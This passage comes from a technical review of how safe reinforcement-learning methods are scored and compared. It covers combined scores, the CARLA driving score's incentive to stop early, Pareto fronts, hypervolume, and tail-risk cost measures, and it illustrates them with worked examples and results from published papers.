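|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor repairs, no random failures | SACLag and SACPID (11,461, −274) | 40 | TRPOLag (19.9, −1,273) |
| Compressor repairs, random failures | TRPOLag (21.4, −1,217) | 53 | TRPOLag (21.4, −1,217) |
| Power stations | FOCOPS (0, −220,312) | 92 | TRPOLag (9.2, −218,334) |
| Blending of raw materials | FOCOPS (180, 0.01) | 51 | none |

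In the first environment, the winners' cost was more than 450 times the limit. The agent's return is the negative of its spending on production and outside purchases, and unmet customer demand counts as cost. An agent can therefore get a high return by making very little. Ramanujam and colleagues report that SACLag had the highest rates of unmet demand and maintenance failures and that SACPID behaved in much the same way, so their schedules would probably not be the best choice for a factory.

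By contrast, FOCOPS scores better than TRPOLag in the power station result, although both were within the limit and TRPOLag spent about 1 percent less money. This is because S_α keeps improving as cost falls, all the way down to zero. If reducing cost below 25 adds no safety, TRPOLag is the better choice.

In the blending problem, FOCOPS had almost no return and still exceeded the cost limit sevenfold, while SACLag had a return of 524 and a cost of 33,597. Because FOCOPS is lowest on both return and cost and SACLag is highest on both, the vote splits almost evenly, and FOCOPS wins 51 to 50. It wins the deciding vote, at α = 0.5, only because its return was 0.01 rather than 0.

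Two of TRPOLag's three wins came from production-scheduling problems in which every algorithm had a cost of at least 71. Ramanujam and colleagues separately count how often each algorithm met the cost limit, which helps readers avoid misreading the labels. TRPOLag met it in five environments, SACLag in two and SACPID in one. The conclusion that TRPOLag did best looks sound, because it also led on this count and was undominated most often.

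### Multiplying return by a safety factor

Another family of scores multiplies instead of subtracting. Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, introduced SEditor, which uses two neural networks. One proposes an action that should earn a high return, and the other changes the action if it looks unsafe. To compare SEditor with other methods, they defined the *safety-weighted utility*:

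SWU = min(1, target violation rate / measured violation rate) × (utility / utility of an unconstrained agent)

Utility is either the return or the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. The violation rate is the average cost per time step near the end of training. A method that meets the target gets a safety factor of 1, and lowering its violation rate further does not raise the factor. A method whose violation rate is twice the target gets a factor of 0.5.

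Yu, Xu and Zhang tested five methods on 12 Safety Gym tasks and two car-racing tasks, with nine training runs each. They allowed one violation in every 2,000 steps, a fiftieth of the usual Safety Gym rate, and gave the robots better lidar so that they could detect obstacles precisely enough to meet it. These were the average scores:

| Method | Safety-weighted utility |
|---|---|
| SEditor | 1.10 |
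| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty and a double-size network | 0.67 |
| FOCOPS | 0.11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.04 |
| SAC, no constraint | 0.03 |

Unconstrained SAC is its own baseline, so its utility ratio is always 1 and its score equals its safety factor. An average of 0.03 means it missed the target by a wide margin on every task.

SEditor's average is above 1 because the baseline was sometimes weak. The safety factor cannot exceed 1, so a score above 1 means the method achieved more utility than the unconstrained agent. SEditor scored 1.78 on the second Push level with the Point robot and 1.28 on one of the racing tasks. In that racing task, the constrained agents were penalised for leaving the track, which helped them learn where to drive. Unconstrained SAC lacked this guidance and often got lost.

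Dividing by a weak baseline gives that task more influence on the average. It doesn't change the ranking within the task, because every method's utility is divided by the same number. The four tasks on which SEditor scored well above 1 account for about 70 percent of its lead over the next-best method. On the other ten, SEditor averages 0.92 and the next-best method 0.74. A reader who sees only the overall averages, 1.10 and 0.67, would expect a much bigger difference on a typical task. The lead was also smaller in a rerun of 10 million steps, at 1.04 against 0.89.

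A larger problem is that return can make up for violations here too. In the invented example, suppose the cost limit is 20 and the unconstrained agent earns a return of 26. B's middle setting, (25, 21), exceeds the limit, but with a safety factor of 20/25 and a utility ratio of 21/26, it scores 0.65. A's middle setting, (15, 16), stays within the limit, with a safety factor of 1 and a utility ratio of 16/26, but again scores lower, at 0.62.

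The exchange rate behind this result is implicit in the formula. Above the limit, the score is proportional to return divided by cost, so a policy keeps its score if both rise by the same percentage. At (25, 21), a policy needs 0.84 more return to offset one more unit of cost. At (60, 26), it needs only 0.43. An extra violation therefore takes less return to offset in a policy that already has many, which is hard to justify if each violation is a separate accident.

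Yu, Xu and Zhang describe the score as "a soft indicator" of dominance. This is true in one sense: if returns are positive, a policy with more return and less cost never scores lower. But the score also gives one of (25, 21) and (15, 16) a higher score than the other, even though neither dominates.

The formula can rank policies wrongly when returns are negative. If two policies both earn −10 and one of them has twice the permitted cost, multiplying its return by 0.5 raises its score to −5, so the unsafe policy ranks higher. Yu, Xu and Zhang note that the return has to be positive, so the score cannot be used in most of the SafeOR-Gym environments.

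### The driving score that favoured stopping

The CARLA leaderboard ranks self-driving systems in a simulator, whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning. Its main measure, the driving score, is also a product. For each route, it multiplies the percentage completed by an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction.

In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each offence multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Two collisions with vehicles give a penalty of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36.

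The penalty multiplier shrinks exponentially with the number of offences, while route completion grows in proportion to distance. On a long route, a system that offends regularly therefore scores higher if it stops early. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route. If it stops after two kilometres, it has completed 20 percent of the route with a multiplier of 0.36 and scores 7.2. If it drives to the end, it has completed 100 percent with a multiplier of about 0.006 and scores about 0.6.

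Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop. If a system's penalty is multiplied by I for each kilometre on average, its expected score after completing a fraction x of a route L kilometres long is roughly

score(x) = 100 × x × I^(xL).

The score is highest if the car stops after −1/ln(I) kilometres, however long the route is. The researchers estimated I at 0.43 for their own driver, TF++, so its best stopping point is 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5 percent of a typical route. On routes of that length, stopping early raises the score of any system with an I below 0.907, meaning one that loses more than about 9 percent of its score per kilometre.

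They then tested the idea by making TF++ stop after about a kilometre and a half. They ran two versions of the driver, one trained on every town in the simulator and one trained without the test town. Each result is an average of three evaluations:

| Training data | Stops early? | Route completed (%) | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All towns | no | 68.5 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
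| All towns | yes | 11.5 | 0.43 | 5.10 |
| Test town withheld | no | 50.2 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Test town withheld | yes | 10.9 | 0.34 | 3.73 |

Stopping early multiplied the first driver's score by more than five and the second's by more than three, although neither drove any better. The first driver's infraction penalty looked about ten times better only because the car covered less road. The Doggo robots that never learned to walk had low costs for much the same reason.

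No leading entry on the official test routes completed more than 18.1 percent of the distance on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, whether on purpose or not. Cars that got stuck could also explain low completion, but CARLA, the leaderboard's organiser, reached a similar view when it announced a new version for March 2025. It said participants had learned over time that the way to get a high score was to end the simulation partway through the route.

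Two later papers describe the same flaw. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that the best score under the old formula was only 6.8 out of 100. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) observes that the score can fall as a car completes more of its route, even if the car commits infractions at a constant rate, and that the effect is strongest on long routes. The paper keeps the official score for benchmarks with shorter routes and uses a replacement for those with long routes.

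Zimmerlin and colleagues multiply route completion by the penalty per kilometre instead of the total penalty. Since the penalty per kilometre doesn't grow with distance, driving further always raises the expected score.

CARLA chose a different repair. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the infraction penalty is

P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j),

where n_j is the number of offences of type j and c_j is a coefficient: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. The car that hits one vehicle per kilometre now scores 8.3 if it stops after two kilometres and 12.5 if it finishes the route.

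The new formula removes the incentive to stop early when offences come at a steady rate, but not when they come in clusters. A car that has driven 90 percent of a route without an offence scores 90. If it then hits a pedestrian while finishing the route, its score drops to 50. A system that can predict a dangerous stretch may therefore still score higher by stopping before it.

The repair also reduced the penalty for repeated harm. A car that finishes its route after hitting two pedestrians scores 25 under the old formula and 33 under the new one. A car that drives 30 percent of the route without an offence and then stops scores 30 under both, so only the new formula ranks it below the car that hit two people. This change in ranking, along with the general rise in scores, is a reason to follow CARLA's advice against comparing scores between the two versions.

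### Why a single score is still useful

Someone deploying a robot has to choose one policy from the trade-off curve. Choosing a policy with cost 25 and return 21 over one with cost 15 and return 16 accepts ten more units of cost for five more of return, which makes sense only if a unit of cost is worth less than half a point of return. The choice therefore implies a weight on cost, even if nobody states it. A program that searches through thousands of settings also needs a rule for deciding which to keep.

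Reporting a single cost limit also involves a value judgement, because it gives cost no weight below the limit and infinite weight above it. Readers can at least dispute a stated weight, and SafeLife gives an example of such an argument.

SafeLife is a test of whether agents avoid side effects, meaning damage that nobody told them to avoid. The non-profit Partnership on AI announced its public ranking in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* in October 2020. Agents complete tasks on levels that contain existing patterns, and the side-effect measure is the average proportion of those patterns that an agent disrupts. Weights & Biases, the company that hosts the leaderboard, gives the score as

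score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

where length is the number of steps an agent takes to finish a level. The same page says that there are many other ways to combine performance and safety.

Readers can see the exchange rates in this formula and object to them. Disrupting a tenth of the patterns subtracts 20 points and finishing 800 steps sooner adds 20, so an agent can make up for the damage by being fast. Someone who thinks speed should never excuse damage can drop the middle term and rank the agents again. Readers can also object to CARLA's coefficients, which make hitting one pedestrian as bad as running four stop signs.

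If a paper reports average return and average cost, readers can re-rank agents by a weighted-Lagrangian score with a different weight w, because the average score equals the average return minus w times the average cost. The CARLA driving score doesn't allow this, because it multiplies completion and penalty on each route before averaging. The first TF++ driver completed an average of 68.5 percent of each route, with an average penalty of 0.04. The product of those averages is 2.7, but its driving score was 0.96. A reader who wants to try other coefficients needs the list of offences on each route.

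## Pareto dominance and hypervolume

Researchers can identify the policies on the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, without putting a weight on cost. They can then publish the front and let readers choose a policy from it. But many policies qualify, including some that nobody would use, so researchers often add a number that measures the front as a whole.

### Building a front

Building a front from finished training runs takes four steps:

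1. Measure the cost and return of every trained policy.
2. Pool the policies and sort them by cost. Where two costs are equal, put the higher return first.
3. Go through the list from the lowest cost upwards, and keep a policy only if its return is higher than that of every policy before it.
4. Plot the policies that remain.

For methods A and B in the invented example, the sorted list is (5, 10), (10, 12), (15, 16), (25, 21), (30, 20) and (60, 26). Step 3 removes (30, 20) because B's middle setting, (25, 21), dominates it.

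The line through the remaining points should be a staircase. Someone with a cost limit of 20 has no better policy than (15, 16), so the line should stay flat at 16 until the cost reaches 25. A straight line from (15, 16) to (25, 21) would suggest a policy at (20, 18.5), which is reachable only by flipping a coin between the two policies.

Many published fronts have one point per method, like the nine results that Ji and colleagues report for the Goal task. Such a front shows which trained policies are worth considering, but not what a method could do at another cost. Showing that requires running each method at several settings and drawing a separate front for each method, as Spoor and colleagues did with 25 penalty weights.

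*SHAPO* also compares whole fronts. Its method calculates each update from a slightly worse version of the current policy, which makes learning more cautious where the agent has little experience. This expanded the fronts of several existing algorithms on Safety Gym and MuJoCo tasks. An expanded front is stronger evidence than a single point that looks better, because retuning a method can move it along its own front but not beyond it.

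Some algorithms build the front as part of training. In *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL*, Zhao, Che and colleagues (2026) first train one policy for each objective alone. They then move along the front from each of these policies, add policies where the front is sparsest, pool all the policies and delete the dominated ones. On robot control tasks, this method needed up to 78 percent fewer interactions with the simulator than earlier methods. If the objectives were return and cost, one of the starting policies would learn only to avoid cost, often by standing still because that is easiest.

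### The robot that stands still

Papers sometimes call an undominated policy "Pareto-efficient", but such a policy isn't necessarily good. A policy that keeps a robot still and never incurs any cost is usually Pareto-efficient. A policy with a return of 30 and a cost of 0.1 doesn't dominate it, because the cost is slightly higher. Only a policy with zero cost and a higher return can remove it from the front.

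*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* compares four methods on six tasks at a cost limit of 20. RLSF had the lowest return on every task, but it also had the lowest cost on every task, so it was undominated on all six. The paper's own method, PbCRL, had a higher return than RLSF on every task but was undominated on only four. On the Button task, RLSF's return was −2.73 at a cost of 3.37. A robot that never moved would have a return of about zero on that task, and would dominate RLSF if its cost were no more than 3.37.

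In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) study tasks where any cost is a catastrophe. They observe that CPO often gets its cost low on these tasks while earning very little return. To guard against such policies in their results table, they print dominated results in grey and put a best value in bold only if the return is positive and the probability of a safe episode is at least 50 percent. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but readers can see them and apply others.

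The method with the highest return is also guaranteed a place on the front, however high its cost. A method can therefore qualify by taking either high return or low cost to an extreme that no other method tried.

Being undominated also becomes less impressive as the comparison grows. If methods had random, unrelated returns and costs, an average of about 2.9 out of ten would be undominated, or 3.6 out of 20. Adding objectives has a larger effect. With ten methods, a third objective raises the average to 5.1 and a fourth to 6.9. SafeOR-Gym drops dominated algorithms before ranking the rest, and this step therefore removes fewer algorithms when a benchmark has more objectives. Real returns and costs usually rise together, which leaves even more methods undominated than random scores would.

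When there is also a cost limit, unsafe policies may need to be removed before dominated ones. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy can be the best choice among safe policies even though an unsafe one dominates it. Suppose a delivery robot's objectives are speed and energy use, with a limit on collisions. A reckless policy may be faster and use less energy than every safe one. Removing dominated policies first would then eliminate all the safe ones, and removing unsafe policies next would leave nothing. The order makes no difference if the limited cost is itself one of the objectives, because a policy over the limit then can't dominate one within it.

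### Fronts from 200 policies

A Pareto front can leave much unclear, as *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, December 2024) shows. Its agents received safety rules in plain English, such as not stepping on grass after touching lava. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule, so the average cost is the share of episodes with a violation.

Researchers trained three safe learning algorithms in two ways. In the first, the agent received a cost only when it broke the rule. In the second, a model estimated a cost at every step by comparing the rule with the agent's behaviour so far. They then plotted 200 policies trained in each way, marked the undominated ones and joined them with a curve.

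Dong and colleagues prefer the front "closer to the origin", and conclude that estimated costs work better. But their vertical axis shows reward, so the best corner of the chart is the top left. The origin is the point with no cost and no reward, where a robot that stands still would be. Preferring the front closer to the origin would make sense if both axes showed something harmful.

It is also unclear how the 200 policies differ, so the curve could show a trade-off that a user can control, or only the luckiest of many similar runs.

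Their table of averages is easier to interpret. Each entry is (cost, return):

| Task | Algorithm | Estimated cost at every step | Cost only at a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | PPO-Lagrangian | (0.28, 2.70) | (0.61, 2.71) |
| Grid world | CPPO-PID | (0.28, 2.01) | (0.40, 2.00) |
| Grid world | FOCOPS | (0.48, 1.52) | (0.58, 1.53) |
| Robot Goal task | PPO-Lagrangian | (0.19, 0.23) | (0.26, 0.22) |
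| Robot Goal task | CPPO-PID | (0.11, 0.36) | (0.35, 0.35) |
| Robot Goal task | FOCOPS | (0.10, 0.02) | (0.41, −0.63) |

Estimated costs led to fewer violations in all six comparisons and never lowered return by more than 0.01. The conclusion therefore seems correct, although the stated test for it is wrong.

Pooling the results within each task is less useful. In the grid world, the two undominated policies are PPO-Lagrangian with estimated costs and PPO-Lagrangian without them. The second stays on the front because its return is 0.01 higher, although it breaks the rule more than twice as often and each return has a standard deviation of 0.11. On the Goal task, FOCOPS with estimated costs stays on the front because its cost is 0.01 lower than CPPO-PID's, although its return is almost zero.

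### Computing hypervolume

A front is hard to put in a results table, so researchers often summarise it in one number. Some measures use the distance to the true front, which is unknown for these benchmarks. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts these with volume measures, which need only a chosen reference point. The best known volume measure is *hypervolume*, which is an area when the objectives are return and cost.

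The *reference point* is a high cost and a low return that together bound the region. Each policy dominates a rectangle that stretches from its own cost up to the reference cost, and from its return down to the reference return. Hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition for any number of objectives.

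For n undominated policies sorted by cost, with operating points (c₁, r₁) to (cₙ, rₙ) inside the region, the formula is

H = (c₂ − c₁)(r₁ − r_ref) + (c₃ − c₂)(r₂ − r_ref) + … + (c_ref − cₙ)(rₙ − r_ref).

With a reference cost of 60 and a reference return of 0, the areas are:

- A: 10 × 10 + 15 × 16 + 30 × 20 = 940
- B: 15 × 12 + 35 × 21 + 0 × 26 = 915

A has the larger hypervolume. B's reckless policy, (60, 26), adds nothing because it lies on the edge of the region. With a reference cost of 100, the extra strip is 40 units wide. It adds 40 × 20 to A's area and 40 × 26 to B's, which puts B ahead. The reference return can change the result too:

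| Reference cost | Reference return | A | B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 260 | 180 | A |
| 60 | 0 | 940 | 915 | A |
| 60 | 10 | 390 | 415 | B |
| 100 | 0 | 1,740 | 1,955 | B |

With a reference return of 0, the method with the largest hypervolume is different above and below a reference cost of about 64. The tasks and policies don't determine whether the reference cost should be 60 or 100.

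When the reference return is 0, the height of the staircase at each cost limit is the best return available within that limit. Dividing the area by the reference cost therefore gives the average best return over all limits from zero to the reference cost, counting the return as zero where no policy meets the limit. For a reference cost of 60, the averages are 15.7 for A and 15.3 for B. Hypervolume thus amounts to a limit sweep that weights every limit in the range equally.

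Few users would want that. If no cost above 25 is acceptable, 91 percent of B's area of 1,955 comes from limits that are too loose to matter. Setting the reference cost to 25 removes this part, but B's middle setting, (25, 21), then adds no area, even though it is the best policy available at a limit of exactly 25. A leads by 260 to 180 because the area still measures performance at every limit up to 25. Someone whose limit is 25 should look at the return at that limit.

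Percentage gains in hypervolume also depend on the reference point, so they mean little unless it is stated. *PRISM* (van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of more than 100 percent over a baseline that receives some of its rewards only at the end of an episode, and up to 32 percent over one that receives them at every step. To see how such figures can vary, suppose two policies have the same cost and earn returns of 10 and 20. The second has 100 percent more hypervolume if the reference return is 0, but only 10 percent more if it is −90.

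### Sparsity and expected utility

*Analyzing the Landscape of the Indicator-based Subset Selection Problem* (2025) notes that hypervolume sometimes favours unevenly spread points, so researchers also use other measures. One is *sparsity*, the average squared distance between neighbouring points on a front. A low value means that a user has closely spaced options. A's sparsity is 188.5, compared with 778 for B. However, deleting A's reckless setting would improve its sparsity to 136, even though users would have fewer policies to choose from.

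*Expected utility* is the score a user would get by picking the best policy on the front, averaged over many possible preferences. If the score is return minus weighted cost, with weights spread evenly from 0 to 1, B leads A slightly, 10.1 to 9.8. If the weights run from 0 to 2, A leads 6.2 to 3.5. The ranking therefore depends on the range of weights, just as hypervolume depends on the reference point.

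Unsupported points also add nothing to expected utility. Adding B's cautious policy, (10, 12), to A's three would raise A's hypervolume from 940 to 950. It would leave A's expected utility unchanged, because no weight makes that policy the best.

Averaging the points on a front is even simpler, but less reliable. Lu and colleagues do this for language models trained to give correct, short and clear answers, but warn that better averages don't guarantee a better front. For example, dropping A's cautious setting would raise its average return from 15.3 to 18 without improving the front.

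*A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (2024) concludes that no single measure is best and that different measures can rank the same algorithms differently. It recommends using several together, which guards against the quirks of any one measure but still has limits.

### What no set of scores can establish

Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) proved in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* that no finite set of scores, each computed from one front at a time, is always enough to determine whether one front is better than another, however the scores are combined. One front is better than another if it has, for every policy on the other front, a policy that is at least as good on every objective, and the two fronts are not identical. The theorem applies to problems with two or more objectives that can take any real value,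 where fronts can have any number of points, even infinitely many.

Intuitively, a fixed number of scores can't distinguish all fronts, because a front can have any number of points and each can move a little without affecting the others. The proof uses a line on which no point dominates another. Any set of points from that line is a possible front, and there are more such sets than possible lists of scores, so some different fronts must have identical scores.

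Suppose two fronts on this line have the same scores, and the first contains several policies, including one, z, that the second lacks. The first front is better than z alone because it contains z and other policies, but the second is not, because none of its policies is as good as z on both objectives. Any rule that uses only the scores must give the same result when comparing each front with z, so it gets one of the comparisons wrong.

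The theorem does not cover fronts with a limited number of points, which are the kind experiments produce. Zitzler and colleagues show that one very long number can encode every coordinate of such a front in its digits. A computer could decode two of these numbers and compare the fronts, but the numbers would not measure how much better one front was. A second theorem applies to scores where higher means better. Detecting dominance with these scores takes at least as many of them as there are objectives, even if each front is a single policy. One such score therefore can't replace both return and cost.

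Hypervolume can still show that one front does not dominate another. A front that dominates another has the larger hypervolume, provided that the region includes all the points. A's lead of 940 to 915 therefore rules out that B's front dominates A's, but A's front could dominate B's or the two could cross. With the second reference point, B leads by 1,955 to 1,740, so A's front does not dominate B's either, and the two must cross.

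The theorem doesn't apply to scores computed from two fronts at once. Zitzler and colleagues recommend one such score, the *epsilon indicator*, which measures how much one front would have to improve to match or beat every point on the other. Under its additive form, A would need to improve by 6 units on both return and cost to match B, and B would need to improve by 5 to match A. Since both numbers are positive, neither front is better. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) likewise says that researchers can determine whether one front is better from this indicator but not from a pair of hypervolumes. However, the additive form treats a unit of return and a unit of cost as equal, so its value depends on how researchers scale them.

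With only two objectives, readers can also compare the curves directly, without a reference point or a common scale. At cost limits from 5 up to 10, only A has a feasible policy. B has the higher return from 10 up to 15, A from 15 up to 25, and B again from 25 upwards. A researcher who wants to improve B can see that it lacks a good policy at costs between 15 and 25.

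## What the cost axis measures

Readers can compare two fronts curve by curve without choosing weights or a reference point, but they still assume that the horizontal axis measures safety adequately. That axis usually shows average cost per episode, and two policies with the same average can be dangerous in different ways.

Suppose two policies, Steady and Spiky, both earn a return of 15 at an average cost of 10. Steady incurs 10 units in every episode. Spiky incurs 100 units in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. They share the operating point (10, 15), so a chart of return against cost shows them as a single dot. Other measures separate them:

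- *Safety probability* is the share of episodes without any unsafe event.
- The 99% *quantile* is the lowest cost that at least 99 percent of episodes do not exceed.
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5 percent.

| Measure | Steady | Spiky | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Episodes over a limit of 25 | 0% | 10% | Steady |
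| Safety probability | 0% | 90% | Spiky |
| 90% quantile | 10 | 0 | Spiky |
| 99% quantile | 10 | 100 | Steady |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10 | 100 | Steady |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10 | 50 | Steady |

Moving the quantile from 90 to 99 percent reverses the verdict, because a quantile ignores how bad the episodes beyond it are. CVaR takes them into account. For the worst fraction f of episodes, it equals

CVaR = min over η of [η + E[max(0, C − η)] / f],

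where C is the cost of one episode. For Spiky with f = 0.2, the minimum is at η = 0 and equals 10/0.2, or 50. Half of the episodes in that worst fifth cost 100 and the other half cost nothing.

### Averages and tails

Agents trained under a limit on average cost can learn to behave a little like Spiky. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trained agents to balance a double pendulum. Those trained with CPO or TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on average by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

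Their own method, Sauté, aims to keep every single episode within the limit. Besides showing the agent its remaining cost allowance, as PPOSauté does in CRAX, it replaces the task reward with a penalty once the allowance is gone. Sootla and colleagues compared it with other methods on a version of the Goal task with one fixed unsafe region near the goal. These are the costs for the Car robot:

| Method | Average | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
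|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

PID-Lagrangian's average cost was 31 percent lower than that of unconstrained TRPO, but the 99% quantile of its cost was 22 percent higher. Whether PID-Lagrangian looks safer than TRPO therefore depends on which of these two statistics a paper reports.

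Even the 99% quantile can miss rare episodes with high costs. Sauté's is zero, so at most one episode in 100 had any cost. Its average cost is 0.22, so those episodes must have averaged about 22 or more. The CVaR of the worst 1 percent would show this.

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) plot tail cost on the cost axis. The method trains five networks to predict cost and penalises actions on which the predictions disagree. They compared it with six other methods on five tasks, with five training runs each, and plotted return against the CVaR of cost for the worst 5 percent of episodes. No other method had both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR than BCPPO on any task.

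That result does not carry over to average cost. These are two of the results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with cost measured per step:

| Method | Return | Average cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 773 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| WCSAC | 3,129 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

WCSAC is a version of SAC that constrains tail cost. It dominates BCPPO when the axis shows average cost, but neither method dominates the other when the axis shows CVaR. BCPPO's place on the front in all five tasks depends on differences in cost that are within the noise.

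A change to a method can also move average cost and CVaR in opposite directions. When Hou and colleagues stopped rescaling the reward and cost signals separately, BCPPO's average cost on the Push task fell from 0.290 to 0.171 while its CVaR rose from 0.515 to 0.934. The CVaR had a standard deviation of 1.479 across five runs, so one or two bad runs probably explain the rise.

Across all 175 runs in the main comparison, 18 final policies met the limit on average while their CVaR exceeded it. The true number could well be higher. Each policy ran for only 20 test episodes, so the worst 5 percent is a single episode and the CVaR is just the highest cost observed. If a disaster happens once in 100 episodes, a test of 20 episodes will miss it about 82 percent of the time.

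The harm this axis represents is also unclear. Hou and colleagues replaced the benchmarks' own costs with an artificial one, which combines a small penalty for large actions with a spike of 5 or 10 units when the robot's observations are large overall. They describe it as a controlled stress test, not a model of a physical hazard.

### Counting clean episodes

Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit suits gradual harms, such as wear or a draining battery, but not collisions with people. They therefore set the limit to zero for SB-TRPO and the ten methods they compared it with. Each SB-TRPO update must achieve a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward.

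The choice of measure makes no difference when the average cost is exactly zero. Cost can't be negative, so a zero average means every episode had zero cost, and every quantile and CVaR is zero too. But no method came close to perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks, so the choice still affects the results there.

Alongside average return and cost, Wagner and colleagues report safety probability and *safe reward*. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. Suppose eight out of ten episodes have no violations and return 20 each, while the other two have violations and return 40 each. The ordinary average return is 24, the safety probability is 0.8 and the safe reward is 16.

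Safe reward equals safety probability times the average return of episodes without violations, so a chart of safe reward against safety probability counts safety on both axes. When returns are negative, a violation also improves the score, because an episode with a return of −5 counts as 0 instead of −5 if it includes a violation.

Safety probability shows violations that the customary limit of 25 on average cost would allow. On the second Goal level with the Point robot, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18, which would count as safe under that limit. Its safety probability was 0.68, so about a third of its episodes contained a violation.

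The measure also changes which methods are dominated. These are three of Wagner and colleagues' eleven results on Swimmer Velocity, where a swimming robot has to stay below a speed limit:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Safe reward | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 49 | 0.87 | 48 | 0.98 |
| CUP | 38 | 0.14 | 34 | 0.90 |
| P3O | 110 | 0.22 | 94 | 0.88 |

Which methods are dominated depends on the metrics used, even when the training runs are the same. SB-TRPO dominates CUP on safe reward and safety probability, and none of the other ten methods dominates SB-TRPO on those metrics. When the same runs are compared on return and average cost, P3O dominates SB-TRPO, and no method dominates CUP.

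SB-TRPO and CUP differ here in much the same way as Spiky and Steady. SB-TRPO broke the speed limit in about 2 percent of episodes, so the average cost of those episodes must have been roughly 40 units. CUP broke it in 10 percent of episodes, which averaged about 1.4 units. SB-TRPO's average cost across all episodes had a standard deviation of 3.24, so that average may come from a few bad episodes. If any speeding would wreck the robot, SB-TRPO is the better choice. If the damage grows with time spent speeding, the average cost matters more, and CUP's is lower.

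Wagner and colleagues also reran four other methods with a limit of 15. CPO's safety probability on Swimmer Velocity fell from 0.99 to 0.001, so nearly every episode contained some speeding. Like Steady, an agent can meet a limit on average cost while incurring a small cost in every episode.

### Harm during training

All of these measures can describe a finished policy, but a robot trained in the real world can also do harm during training. Ray and colleagues expect training to move from simulators to the real world, because complex situations such as interactions with people are hard to simulate. They recommend measuring safety over all of the agent's actual experience. Wagner and colleagues assume training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, so they do not consider safety during training.

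Ray and colleagues measure cost rate, the cost per training step, a choice they acknowledge is potentially controversial. They give several arguments for it. One is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened per step. Another is that the cost rate is simply related to the cost limit. If the cost rate times the average episode length is at or below the limit, training episodes met the limit on average. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the cost rate has to be 0.025 or less.

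Unlike total cost, cost rate also allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. Ray and colleagues warn that this works poorly when the lengths are very different, because averaging over a long run can hide early harm. Suppose an agent has a cost rate of 0.1 for its first million steps and 0.01 after that. Its overall cost rate is 0.019 after 10 million steps and 0.011 after 100 million. The longer run looks safer, although its total cost is almost six times as high.

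They also admit that cost rate does not show oscillation. A run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as one with a constant cost per episode, although the unstable run is clearly less desirable.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, raise a related problem, which is that cost rate doesn't distinguish one long violation from many brief ones. They argue that long violations do more harm, and that brief ones at the edge of an unsafe zone teach the agent more about where the boundary lies. Their alternative is *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which they calculate as follows:

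1. Divide training into three equal parts and pick one.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
3. In each rollout, which is the batch of episodes collected between updates, keep only the highest of these values.
4. Across all rollouts in that part of training, keep the highest 10 percent.
5. Average them.

An episode of 50 steps whose longest violation lasts eight steps has a value of 0.16, however many shorter violations it contains.

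Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms on their own Circle2D tasks and three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. In Circle2D, an agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a circular unsafe zone, and has to reach a safe corridor inside the zone by going around the edge. In two comparisons, EMCC and cost rate disagree:

| Task | Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training | Final cost |
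|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, level 3 | CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 | 8.28 |
| Circle2D, level 3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 | 0.01 |
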